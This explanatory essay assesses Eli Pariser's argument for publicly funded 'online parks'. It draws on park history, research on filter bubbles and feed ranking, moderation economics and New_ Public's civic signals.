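# Eli Pariser's case for online parks: the argument for digital public infrastructure

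## What Pariser proposed and where the idea came from

An online park is an online social space that is open to everyone and exists for public benefit rather than profit. The American activist and writer Eli Pariser proposed the idea in *To Mend a Broken Internet, Create Online Parks* (2020), an essay for Wired magazine. He argued that the internet has no equivalent of a town's parks, libraries and squares, and that social platforms built to sell attention cannot take their place. He wanted to build such places online and staff them with people skilled in looking after them.

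Wired published the essay on 13 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election and in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. With the election coming, Pariser wrote that the country's digital public sphere had been failing for some time, and that technologies meant to connect people had inflamed their arguments. The pandemic had sped up the move of everyday conversation onto social media and messaging services, which companies had designed to make money from attention. He called these services quasi-public spaces: privately owned places that people use as if they were public. He thought venture-backed companies were bad at running them, because they chase growth, leave decisions to a few similar people and neglect the daily upkeep. His model for something better was his local park.

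### The park and the walled garden

Fort Greene Park covers about 30 acres in Brooklyn. Pariser says it has a farm stand, house-music parties, a Halloween costume contest for dogs, and soccer games with cursing in at least five languages. Protesters also rallied there in one of New York's first major Black Lives Matter demonstrations after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Pariser sees this as a strength of the park because he wants public space to have room for conflict as well as festivals.

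Pariser bases his argument on the park's origin. In 1846 Walt Whitman, not yet famous as a poet, was editing the Brooklyn Daily Eagle. By Pariser's account, New York City then had no public parks, only walled commercial pleasure gardens for people who could afford to enter. Whitman used the newspaper to call for a park open to everyone, especially the working-class immigrants crowded into shanties along nearby Myrtle Avenue. Pariser reads Whitman as seeing such parks as part of what a democracy needs, because strangers who shared them could come to think of themselves as a "we".

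Pariser links 1846 to the present through the term "walled garden", which technologists use for a service such as Facebook or Twitter whose corporate owner has total control over what happens inside. He takes the phrase as a literal reference to the old pleasure gardens. Anyone may join Facebook, but its owner makes the rules, as the proprietors of the gardens did. The comparison doesn't depend on this etymology, for which he offers no evidence, and people walled gardens for many reasons long before New Yorkers sold tickets to them.

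Pariser is right about the pleasure gardens, but he leaves out their racial exclusion. Scribner (2017), in *Cultivating 'cities in the wilderness'*, describes the New York gardens of the 1760s as private, seasonal, walled-off businesses that admitted any white person who could afford a ticket. A concert and fireworks at the Ranelagh garden in 1765 cost two shillings and threepence, when a bar of fine soap cost a shilling. Scribner thinks the fee reasonable, so the harshest exclusion at that date was racial. Such gardens were still open in Whitman's day. Circus in America, an online history archive, places both Vauxhall and Niblo's Garden on Broadway in the late 1840s. Pariser is also right that there were shanties. The Brooklyn Eagle's *Visit Walt Whitman's park on his 200th birthday* (2019) draws on a 1978 report by the city's landmarks commission, which describes a big shantytown on Myrtle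 Avenue and Whitman's two-year campaign, starting in March 1846, for greenery and fresh air for working-class families.

New York City had public parks by the 1840s, contrary to the claim that it had none. The city first designated Bowling Green, a small square at the foot of Broadway, as a park in 1733, according to the parks department's historical sign. The Battery, at Manhattan's southern tip, had become a popular promenade and park by the 1840s, according to the Walt Whitman Archive. Whitman knew both the Battery and the open ground that New Yorkers called the Park. In an editorial of 9 July 1846, included in *The gathering of the forces*, a collection of his journalism, he answered a paragraph in a New York newspaper which held that Fort Greene would have to give way to building. If commerce was so irresistible, he asked the New Yorkers, why not build over their own Park and "cut down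 the trees on your Battery"?

Fort Greene was not in New York City either. Brooklyn had been a separate city since 1834, as the history site Bunk notes, and it joined New York in 1898. Pariser's claim does hold in a weaker form, because New York had no large park and few small ones. American Heritage describes how William Cullen Bryant, another poet turned newspaper editor, pointed out in 1844 that New York was expanding up Manhattan without a single park to compare with the royal parks of London.

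Whitman's part was also smaller than the essay suggests. According to NYC Parks' *Fort Greene Park*, the City of Brooklyn designated the site for a public park in 1845, the year before Whitman took over the Eagle. He rallied support for a project that already existed, the state legislature passed an act in 1847 to secure the land, and workers finished the improvements by 1850. A bronze tablet in the park, transcribed in NYC Parks' *Fort Greene Park Landmarks Tablet*, credits his campaigning and dates the designation to 1848. People were already using the hill, and NYC Parks' *Fort Greene Playground* quotes Whitman in June 1846 on the crowds there the day before. His opponents in the July editorial are people who want to build on the ground and a few Brooklynites with what he calls jealous or pecuniary motives, not the owners of pleasure gardens.

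The comparison still holds, because Pariser needs only a case where the market offered recreation to those who could pay and a public body decided to offer it to everyone, and Brooklyn in the 1840s is one. But the corrected story is a harder precedent to follow than the one in Wired. A city government chose the ground, an editor built support, and a legislature passed a law to secure the land, whereas the internet has no city government to take the first step.

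Public ownership of a park did not guarantee public access. In 1819 New York's Common Council gave the families living around Bowling Green exclusive use of it in return for tending it, and the arrangement lasted until about the middle of the century. In an article in the Walt Whitman Archive, Whitman protested that ragged children were whipped for playing, while rich children played on the Battery every day without objection. If online parks are to admit everyone, someone will have to make and enforce rules that keep them open.

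### From filter bubbles to places

Pariser started from a different problem, personalisation, before he arrived at the idea of parks. He had run MoveOn.org, a progressive campaigning group, and in 2011 he published *The Filter Bubble*, which, according to his website, introduced the term. He argued that search engines and social feeds choose what to show each person partly from what that person has clicked on before. People therefore see different versions of the world, which they didn't choose, and can't tell what the filter left out. Over time they meet fewer opposing views, and citizens who share fewer facts find it harder to govern themselves together. Researchers have disputed how strong the effect is. A year after the book, Pariser gained inside experience of the business of winning attention when he co-founded Upworthy, a media company meant to make civic subjects popular. It had more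 than 80 million monthly visitors within two years.

By late 2019 Pariser had changed his mind about the cause. In Schiffer's interview, *Eli Pariser on why we need publicly owned social networks*, published by the technology site The Verge on 12 November 2019, he said that when he wrote the book, he had assumed some of the trouble in civic life came from people not seeing enough of the other side. But he was a liberal who read Fox News, and reading it had only confirmed his bad opinion of it. He now thought that what mattered was how people came into contact, which depended on design.

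If the problem is too little exposure to other views, Facebook could quickly correct it by changing what its feed shows. But a more balanced feed will not help much if the problem is the setting where people meet, and it may only give them new reasons for contempt. Someone has to design that setting, and urban planners have long experience designing settings for strangers.

Pariser asked Schiffer to think of platforms as physical places. The same group of people will lower their voices in a library and raise them in a bar, because they learn from each setting what to expect of one another. A small room allows conversations that a vast crowded one does not. He cited William Whyte, who studied how people use city plazas and hated fixed benches because they always put two sitters too close together or too far apart. People given light metal chairs move them a few inches before sitting down,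 which Whyte saw as a statement of ownership and dignity. Big platforms have one layout for everybody, so users can't make that kind of adjustment. Pariser also thought that the makers of these platforms pay too much attention to code and too little to what he called soft social infrastructure: who is leading, what people are there to do, and what behaviour newcomers see others encourage. He thought Reddit did better than most, since each of its forums has clear rules and its own moderation.

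These illustrations come without evidence that the effects carry over to a screen. Someone who joins an online discussion group usually sees only text and can't see or hear the other members, as a library visitor can. Pariser himself listed the missing nonverbal cues among the things designers of digital squares overlook. His remark about ownership is weaker. He told Schiffer that he wanted some platforms to be publicly owned because people take better care of what they own, and nobody feels responsible for picking up the trash on today's platforms. But people often complain about litter in city parks too. Public ownership gives people a formal stake, but whether they feel it depends on how much say they have and who does the cleaning up.

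At the time of the interview, Pariser had a new project, Civic Signals, which he had co-founded with Talia Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin. It used urban planning as a guide to develop models for platforms that would serve the public. The two were still its co-directors when the Wired essay appeared. The organisation was later renamed New_ Public. TED Radio Hour's *How Can We Reshape Our Digital Platforms To Be More Welcoming Spaces?* (2021) was using the new name by July 2021, when it introduced Pariser and described New_ Public as a project at the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic nonprofit.

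### Zuckerman and public broadcasting

Pariser's essay uses the image of a park, but he took its policy term, "digital public infrastructure", from Ethan Zuckerman, a civic media scholar then teaching at MIT. Zuckerman had raised the idea in the Columbia Journalism Review in late 2019 and set it out in January 2020 in a paper of about 11,000 words for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. He also wrote a short version as a blog post, *Digital Public Infrastructure… and a few words in defense of optimism*.

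Like Pariser, Zuckerman starts from the view that social media serves citizens badly. He argues that this is because its makers designed it to capture attention and personal data for targeting advertisements. A society that wants media good for democracy has to build tools for that purpose, and those tools will probably not make money. Economists call it a market failure when people need a service that no business can profitably supply. The public then has to decide to pay for it through taxes or voluntary contributions, as it does for other things that markets don't provide.

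Zuckerman's precedent is broadcasting. Countries organised radio in very different ways. American stations came to depend on advertising, the Soviet state ran its own service, and Britain set up the BBC, which was funded by a licence fee and had a duty to inform, educate and entertain. Zuckerman uses this history to argue that today's internet is also the result of political and economic choices. The American example supports his case better than the British one, because the BBC had a monopoly and was there almost from the start, while a public internet would have to be built after the commercial one. Public television and National Public Radio arrived in the United States only around 1970, decades after the commercial networks. They remained smaller than those networks but were still useful because they filled gaps in what the networks offered.

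Pariser's proposal is narrower than Zuckerman's but more ambitious. Zuckerman's list includes advertising networks that work without surveillance, search engines that outsiders can audit, research tools for studying what platforms do to people, and social platforms for people who disagree with one another. An online park corresponds only to the last of these. But Zuckerman is content for his tools to leave Facebook's dominance alone, while Pariser writes of products that let millions of people interact, costs in the billions, and an Apollo mission for this generation. A neighbourhood forum and a national network would both fit Pariser's description of an online park, though they would be very different to fund and run.

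The phrase "digital public infrastructure" has a second and now more common meaning. Governments and development agencies use it for the basic systems through which a state and its citizens do business: digital identity, instant payments and the exchange of official records. India's Aadhaar identity numbers and its UPI payment network are the standard examples, and the G20 governments adopted the term in this sense in 2023. These systems let people prove who they are or send money, but they don't give people a place to meet. A government that announces spending on digital public infrastructure almost certainly means these systems, not online parks. The rest of this report uses the term in Zuckerman's sense, to mean online spaces and tools built to serve civic life.

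### Alongside the private platforms

Pariser told Schiffer that people need both private platforms that behave more like good public places and publicly owned ones. He does not oppose commercial social media as such, though the headline in The Verge, which refers to publicly owned social networks, could suggest otherwise. In the Wired essay, he likewise treats private spaces as being as necessary to digital life as cafés, bars and bookshops are to a city. A bookshop will never meet all the needs that a branch library meets, and that is no criticism of the bookshop. Pariser does not ask the government to take over Facebook or break it up, and he does not expect people to leave it. His other precedents are also public institutions created alongside private ones. Public libraries opened across the United States around the turn of the twentieth century while bookshops went on trading, and in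 the 1910s a few Midwestern communities took up the then radical idea of free high school for everyone.

Pariser's most sweeping claim is that no communities have ever survived and grown with private entities alone. He offers no support for it, and it would be hard to defend as a universal claim about history. But online parks would be worth building even if it were false, as long as some things people want from a shared space will never repay an investor and the platforms they use now don't provide them.

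Two later essays took the argument further:

- January 2021, in Politico, with the political theorist Danielle Allen: why democracy needs digital public infrastructure.
- 2022, in Wired: why Twitter under Elon Musk would not be the town square the world needs.

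## Why commercial platforms are said to fail as public spaces

In the Wired essay Pariser gives three reasons why companies built on venture capital make poor public spaces. He doesn't set them out as a formal argument, but they fit into one:

1. Investors want rapid growth, and companies get it by removing friction, so that everything on the screen is relevant to the person looking at it. Public life needs friction.
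2. Rapid growth also calls for a few leaders who decide fast. These people tend to be alike, and they miss harms that they don't suffer themselves.
3. A public space needs constant care from skilled stewards. The bill rises with the number of users, and private owners underpay it.
4. So venture-backed companies make poor public spaces, and people who want good ones need to build some of another kind.

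Friction here means the unplanned encounters, delays and negotiations that come with sharing a place. A steward maintains a community by welcoming members, setting norms and moderating their conversations.

Pariser calls the cost of care the biggest problem, and it is the only one he blames on private ownership in general. A company that grew slowly on subscriptions, for instance, could keep its friction and make decisions slowly. Even if every premise is true, the argument rules out only one kind of owner and doesn't show whether the state, a charity or a cooperative would do better.

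### Whether platforms lack friction

Pariser argues that the more relevant a feed is, the more likely people are to click, come back and bring their friends. He credits this with making Facebook a $750 billion company. In a park, people run into neighbours they would normally avoid, come across events they didn't expect, and have to work things out with groups whose needs differ from theirs. He says social scientists have found that such encounters bind communities, though he names no study.

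Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, disputes Pariser's claim that platforms shield people from opposing views. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, complains that Pariser never defined "filter bubble" and based the idea on anecdotes, such as two friends who got different results when they searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill. Three studies published in 2018 found that people with different interests got largely the same results from Google's search or news services. On social media, most people's contacts come from family, work and hobbies as well as politics, so they still see other opinions. In a 2016 Pew survey, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their politics. More than a quarter of the social media users surveyed had blocked or unfriended someone over political posts, which they wouldn't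 have needed to do if they saw only views they shared.

In a more recent essay, *Simple Explanations in a Complex World*, Bruns argues that the real problem is hyperconnectivity, meaning that people have more sources and connections than they can cope with. He says even extremists follow the other side, citing research that found visitors to Stormfront, a fascist website, were also keen readers of the New York Times.

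By Bruns's strict definition, an echo chamber has to shut its members off almost completely, and a feed can lean heavily one way without doing that. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States in 2020, found that most of what they saw came from like-minded sources. A reviewer of Bruns's book on the subject, writing for an LSE blog, thought his evidence was "less of a fatal blow" to the theory than he suggests.

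Pariser had given up the simple version of the theory by 2019, as he told The Verge, so much of this criticism doesn't apply to him. But it weakens his premise about friction. If feeds regularly expose people to relatives and colleagues who disagree with them, the platforms already provide encounters. His best reply is that they lack negotiation. Soccer players and dog owners who want the same lawn have to settle who gets it, and they will probably see each other again next week. Two people arguing on X have nothing to settle and often have an audience. Pariser uses "friction" for both chance meetings and negotiation, and his premise is more believable if it is mainly about negotiation.

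In late 2017 Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, offered Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated Twitter account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimate was 0.60 points for Republicans who could answer every question about the tweets. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

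Bail and colleagues warned against generalising from their result because they had paid people to read the tweets, couldn't identify what caused the backlash, and had shown participants only prominent voices, who are more partisan than ordinary voters. By contrast, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from the other side's outlets reduced hostility between the parties. Another review, *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, reports that contact between opponents tends to moderate their views offline but apparently not online. So a designer who only adds strangers to a feed can't count on the benefits that Pariser sees in Fort Greene Park.

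### Whether ranking causes the division

Pariser holds that platforms have inflamed people's arguments. If he is right, an obvious possible cause is engagement ranking, in which a platform orders posts by how likely each user is to click, reply or linger.

There is good evidence that engagement ranking makes a feed angrier. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets in both sets. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other party, both by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger than the chronological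 ones, by three-quarters of a standard deviation. Yet users preferred the political tweets in the chronological set to those the algorithm picked.

This supports Pariser's complaint that a company's idea of relevance is a poor guide to what people value. But Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Hostility fell, mostly because users saw fewer tweets attacking their own side, while the level of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. People who choose for themselves may also choose less conflict with the other side, which would make it harder to attract them to an online park.

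Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an angrier feed makes people dislike each other more, using X during the 2024 US election campaign. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, was published in the journal Science in 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model identified political posts that showed at least four of eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence or for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

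Participants who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. But the shifts are small on a 100-point scale, the first could plausibly be as low as 0.15 degrees, and the researchers measured them the day after the one-week experiment ended. They found no significant change in how much people used X. If that holds over longer periods, a company could remove much of the worst material without giving up growth, and the failure Pariser describes would be a company's choice, not something growth requires. X took no part in the experiment, and Stanford University (2025) pointed out that the tool works without the platform's cooperation.

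Broader changes to the feed have done less to improve relations between the parties. The Facebook study cut the content 23,377 people saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 election and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policy and current events. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had shown them. Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party.

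All these experiments changed the feed for a few people while everyone else kept trying to write posts that would rank well. Milli and colleagues note that ranking may change what people write in the first place, and the experiments would not detect such an effect.

A simulation lets researchers change the rules for every user at once. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users who could post, repost and follow one another. A language model generated each user's actions from a description based on a survey of American voters. After 10,000 steps, only about 8% of the ties between users crossed party lines, and the most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers.

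Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers and unequal attention can arise without recommendation algorithms. The better test of this is the version of their model that showed strangers' posts in chronological order, because in their basic network half of each user's feed consisted of much-reposted messages from strangers. In the chronological version, the parties stayed as separate as before, but attention was spread more evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Ranking therefore explains much of the inequality in this model but none of the segregation. Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning did most to mix the parties, but it raised the share of cross-party ties only to about 13%. Larooij and Törnberg blame reposting, because partisan reactions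 determine whose posts spread and who gains followers.

A follow-up co-written by Törnberg has since weakened the case. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, used the same kind of simulation and changed only the descriptions of the artificial users. The original descriptions included lines telling users which party they belonged to and which politicians and groups they loved or hated. Deleting a few of these lines moved the network from almost complete segregation towards the levels of cross-party following measured on Twitter. Users told to hate the other party would hardly respond to a better feed either, so the failure of the 2025 remedies is weaker evidence too. But no version of the descriptions matched all the real-world figures, and *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) found that, in a more abstract model, recommending posts by opinion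 was enough to group like-minded users together.

The human experiments deserve more weight than the simulations. They show that engagement ranking selects angrier posts and that these posts make people feel slightly colder towards the other party, at least for a week, but they don't show that ranking is the main cause of political division or that switching it off would undo the damage. An online park whose only new feature was a chronological feed would probably achieve less than its founders hoped.

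### Who makes the decisions

Pariser's second premise is that "blitz-scaling", the Silicon Valley term for growing as fast as possible to beat competitors, produces leaders with large blind spots. His example is Twitter, which he thinks remained hostile to women and people of colour for so long because the white men in charge didn't get the same harassment. Community board meetings, by contrast, are slow and annoying, but when they work properly, designers have to listen to the people they are designing for.

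In WNYC Studios' *Imagining Our Social Media Future*, he gave an example of what designers can miss. He said women and people of colour in particular were more likely to take part when they could see a page of rules, which one might expect to put newcomers off, because the rules gave a sense of organisation and safety.

Wikipedia is a good test of whether the blind spots come from private ownership, because it is among the largest sites on the web but has no investors and sells no advertising. A nonprofit foundation hosts it, and volunteers write the articles and most of the rules. Yet surveys have repeatedly found that the great majority of its editors are men, and only about a fifth of the biographies in the English edition are of women. Even without venture capital, a narrow group can end up in charge of a site simply because its members arrived first and had time to spare.

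Wikipedia's critics can act on this. Anyone can join the arguments over its rules, which take place on public pages, and people who lose can legally copy the whole encyclopedia and start again elsewhere. Reddit's users have less power. Volunteers run its forums day to day, but a company owns the site. In April 2023 the company announced that it would charge the makers of outside software for access to its data. Many users and moderators relied on that software. The moderators had no vote on the decision, and in June they closed thousands of forums in protest. The company kept the charges and warned that it could replace moderators who kept their forums closed.

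Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022 illustrates the same point, even though the company was 16 years old and had long since stopped growing quickly. Bruns, who otherwise rejects the idea of filter bubbles, treats X under Musk as an exception because he thinks the owner has tilted the system towards his own allies. The journalist Edward Ongweso Jr thinks Musk only made the owner's control visible, and writes in *Directing the Herd*, "The landlord had always been there." Some evidence supports Ongweso. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, and they cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt in 2016, under different owners.

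Pariser is right that a few people can run a huge platform without noticing, or caring about, what it does to others. Fast growth can lead to this, but the lasting fault is that users can't overrule the people in charge.

### Who does the upkeep

Pariser uses "care" to mean the work librarians do when they calm a quarrel in a room shared by young families and people with serious mental illness. Moderators and editors do similar work online, balancing freedom, inclusion and safety. He cites the Maintainers, a network of people who study repair and upkeep, for the view that society admires builders but treats maintenance as dull, feminine and not worth paying for. The cost of this labour also "doesn't scale the way techies like", because more people need more care.

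As stated, this argument doesn't show why a company would spend too little on moderators. Advertising income also rises with the number of users, so a platform could spend a fixed share of it on moderation. Pariser's case needs a further reason, and he could add two. First, trouble can grow faster than membership. Ten people make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs never meet, but a bigger crowd gives each member more strangers to fall out with. Second, advertisers pay for attention, and a quarrel that a steward prevents attracts none. By 2020, about 15,000 people reviewed Facebook's content, most of them employed through contractors. But they mainly judged posts one at a time, rather than getting to know a community and guiding its conversation.

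Wikipedia and Reddit seem to show that moderation costs needn't rise at all, since volunteers do most of the work on both. Pariser could answer that he objects to this very arrangement, because Reddit's shareholders profit from moderators who give up evenings and weekends without pay from the company. Wikipedia has no shareholders, but it doesn't pay its editors either, and their number on the English edition fell for years after 2007 while the site remained hugely popular. Because its editors are writing an encyclopedia together, they can also ask whether a sentence has a source. The steward of a general forum has no such test for deciding whether a joke about the neighbours went too far.

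The need for care comes from a platform's size, so a public owner would face it too. Ownership determines who bears the burden and what happens when they object. Even a city-owned library would have the same weakness as Reddit if it relied on unpaid librarians.

### Where the park comparison gives out

Most of the people in Fort Greene Park live near enough to walk there, only so many fit on the grass, and anyone who has had enough can go home. A social network has no such limits, and it usually becomes more useful as more people join, because each new member is someone else to reach. A new park in Queens takes nothing from Fort Greene and is pleasant even with ten people in it, whereas a new social network with ten members is close to useless unless they already have something in common.

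Ongweso argues that people stay on the big platforms because no alternative exists at the same scale, and that scale "is what makes a public public". That would make it harder to build public spaces alongside the private ones, as Pariser proposes. Ongweso also doubts that better designs can replace politics while the same companies own the system. His objection about scale is serious for a national network but matters much less for a neighbourhood forum, which only has to attract people who live nearby.

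Networks also let anyone reach anyone. A rude man in a park can bother only the people within earshot, but online a thousand strangers can attack one person in an afternoon, and their messages still reach her phone when she goes home. If Bruns is right that people suffer from too many connections, a park's boundaries are an advantage, and the designers of an online park might want to add some. But they would then have to decide who belongs inside, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to admit everyone.

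Real parks have fallen short of that promise too. Free Black New Yorkers founded Seneca Village in upper Manhattan in 1825. By 1855 it had three churches, a school and about 225 residents, roughly two-thirds of them Black and most of the others Irish. Many of the Black residents owned property, which mattered because state law let Black men vote only if they owned at least $250 worth. In the 1850s the city forced the owners to sell their land for Central Park, and by 1857 it had removed everyone.

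Public ownership of a riverfront park in Memphis did not by itself bring together the Black and white people who lived near it. The city was still segregating many of its public parks in 1963, when the Supreme Court refused to give it more time to stop. Decades later, the two groups were leading very separate lives, according to the host of WNYC Studios' *How Urban Planning Could Help Build Better Online Spaces*. Pariser told her that the partnership in charge of the riverfront had been working out how to create spaces where they might connect.

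These differences strengthen the premise about care, because a place without edges needs more looking after than a park does. The premise about friction still holds if friction means that people have to come to terms with one another, though this is easier to arrange among neighbours than among millions of strangers. The premise about decisions applies to more owners than Pariser had in mind, since the people of Seneca Village couldn't overrule their city government either.

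## What an online park would be, who would pay and who would govern

Pariser's 2020 essay left open whether an online park would serve a neighbourhood or a nation. He answered in a second Wired essay in autumn 2022, as Elon Musk took over Twitter. The Henry Luce Foundation, an American grant-making charity, summarises his proposal as an overlapping set of connected spaces, some publicly owned and others run as a public service. He doesn't want a single public Facebook. New_ Public's *Revisiting the public commons* quotes his objection to "a few billionaires or VCs" making key decisions for billions of people. One giant public network would have much the same weakness, since its managers would also decide for everybody.

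### Many small spaces

The model comes from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on commons, which are resources that many people use and nobody can easily fence off. Ostrom found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations under their own rules. Economists had expected herders who shared a pasture to graze it bare unless the state or a private owner took charge. The commons that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, and a way for users to change those rules. Users kept watch on one another, punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily, and had cheap ways of settling disputes. Larger systems were organised as small groups inside bigger ones.

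This favours a forum for one town or school district over a space for the whole world. But a farmer in Ostrom's studies who took water out of turn still had to live with his neighbours and share the canal the next spring. Someone who behaves badly in an online forum can leave or come back under another name, so the penalties Ostrom describes would probably work best online where members also know one another offline.

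Software for connecting small spaces already exists. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, describes Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. Each server has its own rules and funding, and its users can still read posts from the others. A server's owner can stop carrying posts from another server they find intolerable, as many did when Gab, a white nationalist network, adopted the software. Users can choose which rules they want, but they have to understand more than they would to join Instagram. Bluesky is easier to use but depends mainly on one company's servers. A campaign called Free Our Feeds tried to raise $30 million for alternatives to those servers and fell short.

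Keeping up with a dozen small spaces could also become a chore. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, which Zuckerman directs, proposes a "loyal client", an app that collects posts from all of a person's communities and sorts them on that person's behalf.

### The gap, and who would come

Pariser thinks people lack spaces that are free, mixed and well moderated at once. Spaces with two of the three are easier to find. Facebook is free and mixed. A parents' group chat is free and may be well run, but its members tend to know one another already. A forum that charges a subscription can pay its moderators but loses people who can't afford to join. Pariser's example is the public schools of Oakland, California. A plan to close a school would concern families all over a city, who are unlikely to share a group chat.

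An obvious objection is that nobody would use an online park. Pariser replies that people go to the library for the books and find community there as a by-product. Front Porch Forum, which runs a moderated email forum for every town in Vermont, provides some evidence for this. Zuckerman observes that people use it largely to advertise tag sales and find lost pets, but that it became a powerful civic tool during the floods of 2023. He thinks explicitly civic networks are hard to build because most people's lives don't centre on politics.

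Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, instead suggested putting congressional bills online for people to comment on. He told Pariser in an interview, *Ro Khanna makes the case for digital public space*, that he thought this would catch on. The library argument gives a reason for doubt, since a site for discussing bills will mostly attract people who already like discussing them. But that argument also has a weakness, because few other places lend books for free, while anyone with a sofa to sell can already use Facebook. An online park needs to offer something that people want and can't easily get elsewhere, and in a small town that may be a list that all the neighbours read.

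### Fourteen signals in place of clicks

Engagement-driven platforms count clicks and minutes, so the companies that run them can see within hours whether a change has worked. Pariser wrote in 2020 that digital products succeed or fail by their metrics, so public spaces would need metrics of their own. He and Stroud had spent two years looking for suitable ones. According to New_ Public's *Reintroducing the Signals*, their research partners reviewed the academic literature and talked to more than 100 experts in fields from social psychology to urban planning. They also surveyed more than 20,000 people in 20 countries through the polling company YouGov. The survey took place in December 2019, and the accompanying focus groups met in Brazil, Germany, Malaysia, South Africa and the United States, according to New_ Public's *New Report! Digital Platform Experiences During the Pandemic* (2021).

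The researchers settled on 14 qualities, which they called signals and sorted into four groups:

- **Welcome:** invite everyone to participate; ensure people's safety; encourage the humanization of others; keep people's information secure.
- **Understand:** elevate shared concerns; show reliable information; build civic competence; promote thoughtful conversation.
- **Connect:** cultivate belonging; build bridges between groups; strengthen local ties; make power accessible.
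- **Act:** boost community resilience; support civic action.

They deliberately left out civility because "what counts as civil is often defined by dominant groups," as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Better Living Through Community*. They also left out reduced polarization because they saw dehumanization as the real problem. This fits Pariser's view that a good park has room for a protest.

The researchers measure a signal by turning it into a statement and asking users how far they agree. Stroud, Murray and Graham (2024), in *Front Porch Forum*, surveyed the Vermont network's members this way in February 2023. Of about 230,000 members, 13,473 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated Front Porch Forum on each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and did the same for Facebook and Nextdoor, a commercial network for neighbours, if they used them.

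| Signal | What users rated | Front Porch Forum | Facebook | Nextdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage the humanization of others | People treat each other humanely | 4.07 | 2.41 | 3.03 |
| Cultivate belonging | I feel connected to other people and groups | 3.75 | 3.46 | 2.88 |
| Build bridges between groups | I am likely to interact with people unlike me | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.01 |
| Make power accessible | I am likely to reach people in power | 2.72 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

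Front Porch Forum scored higher than Facebook on all 14 signals. Its lead was narrowest on belonging, and even its own members didn't expect to reach people in power through it. The results are biased in its favor because the people comparing it with Facebook already liked it. Only about 6% of members replied, and 63% of those said they opened every issue.

The survey's most useful result for Pariser is that members rated the busiest forums lower than the quietest. After allowing for other differences, Stroud and colleagues found an average rating across the signals of 3.55 in the busiest forums and 3.84 in the quietest. Within a forum, though, the more active members were slightly happier than the less active ones. A manager who judged forums by how much people posted would therefore have favoured the ones that members liked less. The signals measure something that engagement doesn't, although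 the survey can't establish why the busy forums scored lower.

New_ Public reports that when the researchers resurveyed 3,368 of their original respondents in July 2020, fewer than half of each big platform's users said it performed well on any given signal. The scores ranged from 6%, for getting help after a crisis through Facebook Messenger, to 48%, for feeling connected to others on WhatsApp. In *New_ Public Co-director Talia Stroud on Researching Platforms*, an interview with Kramer, Stroud said that no platform was ever likely to satisfy all its users on a signal, and that the signals people rank highest vary by country and platform. Combining the 14 scores into one number therefore means deciding whose priorities count.

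The signals have two further limits as a substitute for clicks. A steward can learn from an annual survey that a forum is getting nastier, but software can't use that survey to choose which of 500 posts to show next. A survey of members also misses people who have already left, including those driven out by abuse, which is a serious gap in a measure meant for places open to everyone.

### Who would pay

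The billions Pariser wrote of in 2020 were for products with millions of users. Small spaces that share software should need much less engineering, but each still needs its own stewards. Pariser could imagine "a guilty-but-loaded tech mogul" becoming this century's Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate who paid for public libraries. But he worried that philanthropists would attach conditions to their money, and preferred a tax on targeted advertising. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had recently proposed one to support things the platforms had eroded, such as local journalism. Fuchs (2018), in *The Online Advertising Tax*, had already suggested using such a tax to fund public service internet platforms.

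Allen and Pariser made the moral argument in their January 2021 Politico essay, *To Thrive, Our Democracy Needs Digital Public Infrastructure*. Google, Facebook and Twitter had drawn advertising money away from local newspapers and other institutions that served the public. Allen and Pariser wrote that part of the companies' profit came from not paying for the harm they caused or the public goods they eroded. They put the companies' combined profits at nearly $33 billion for the third quarter of 2020. The companies' own accounts add up to about $19 billion, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact sum.

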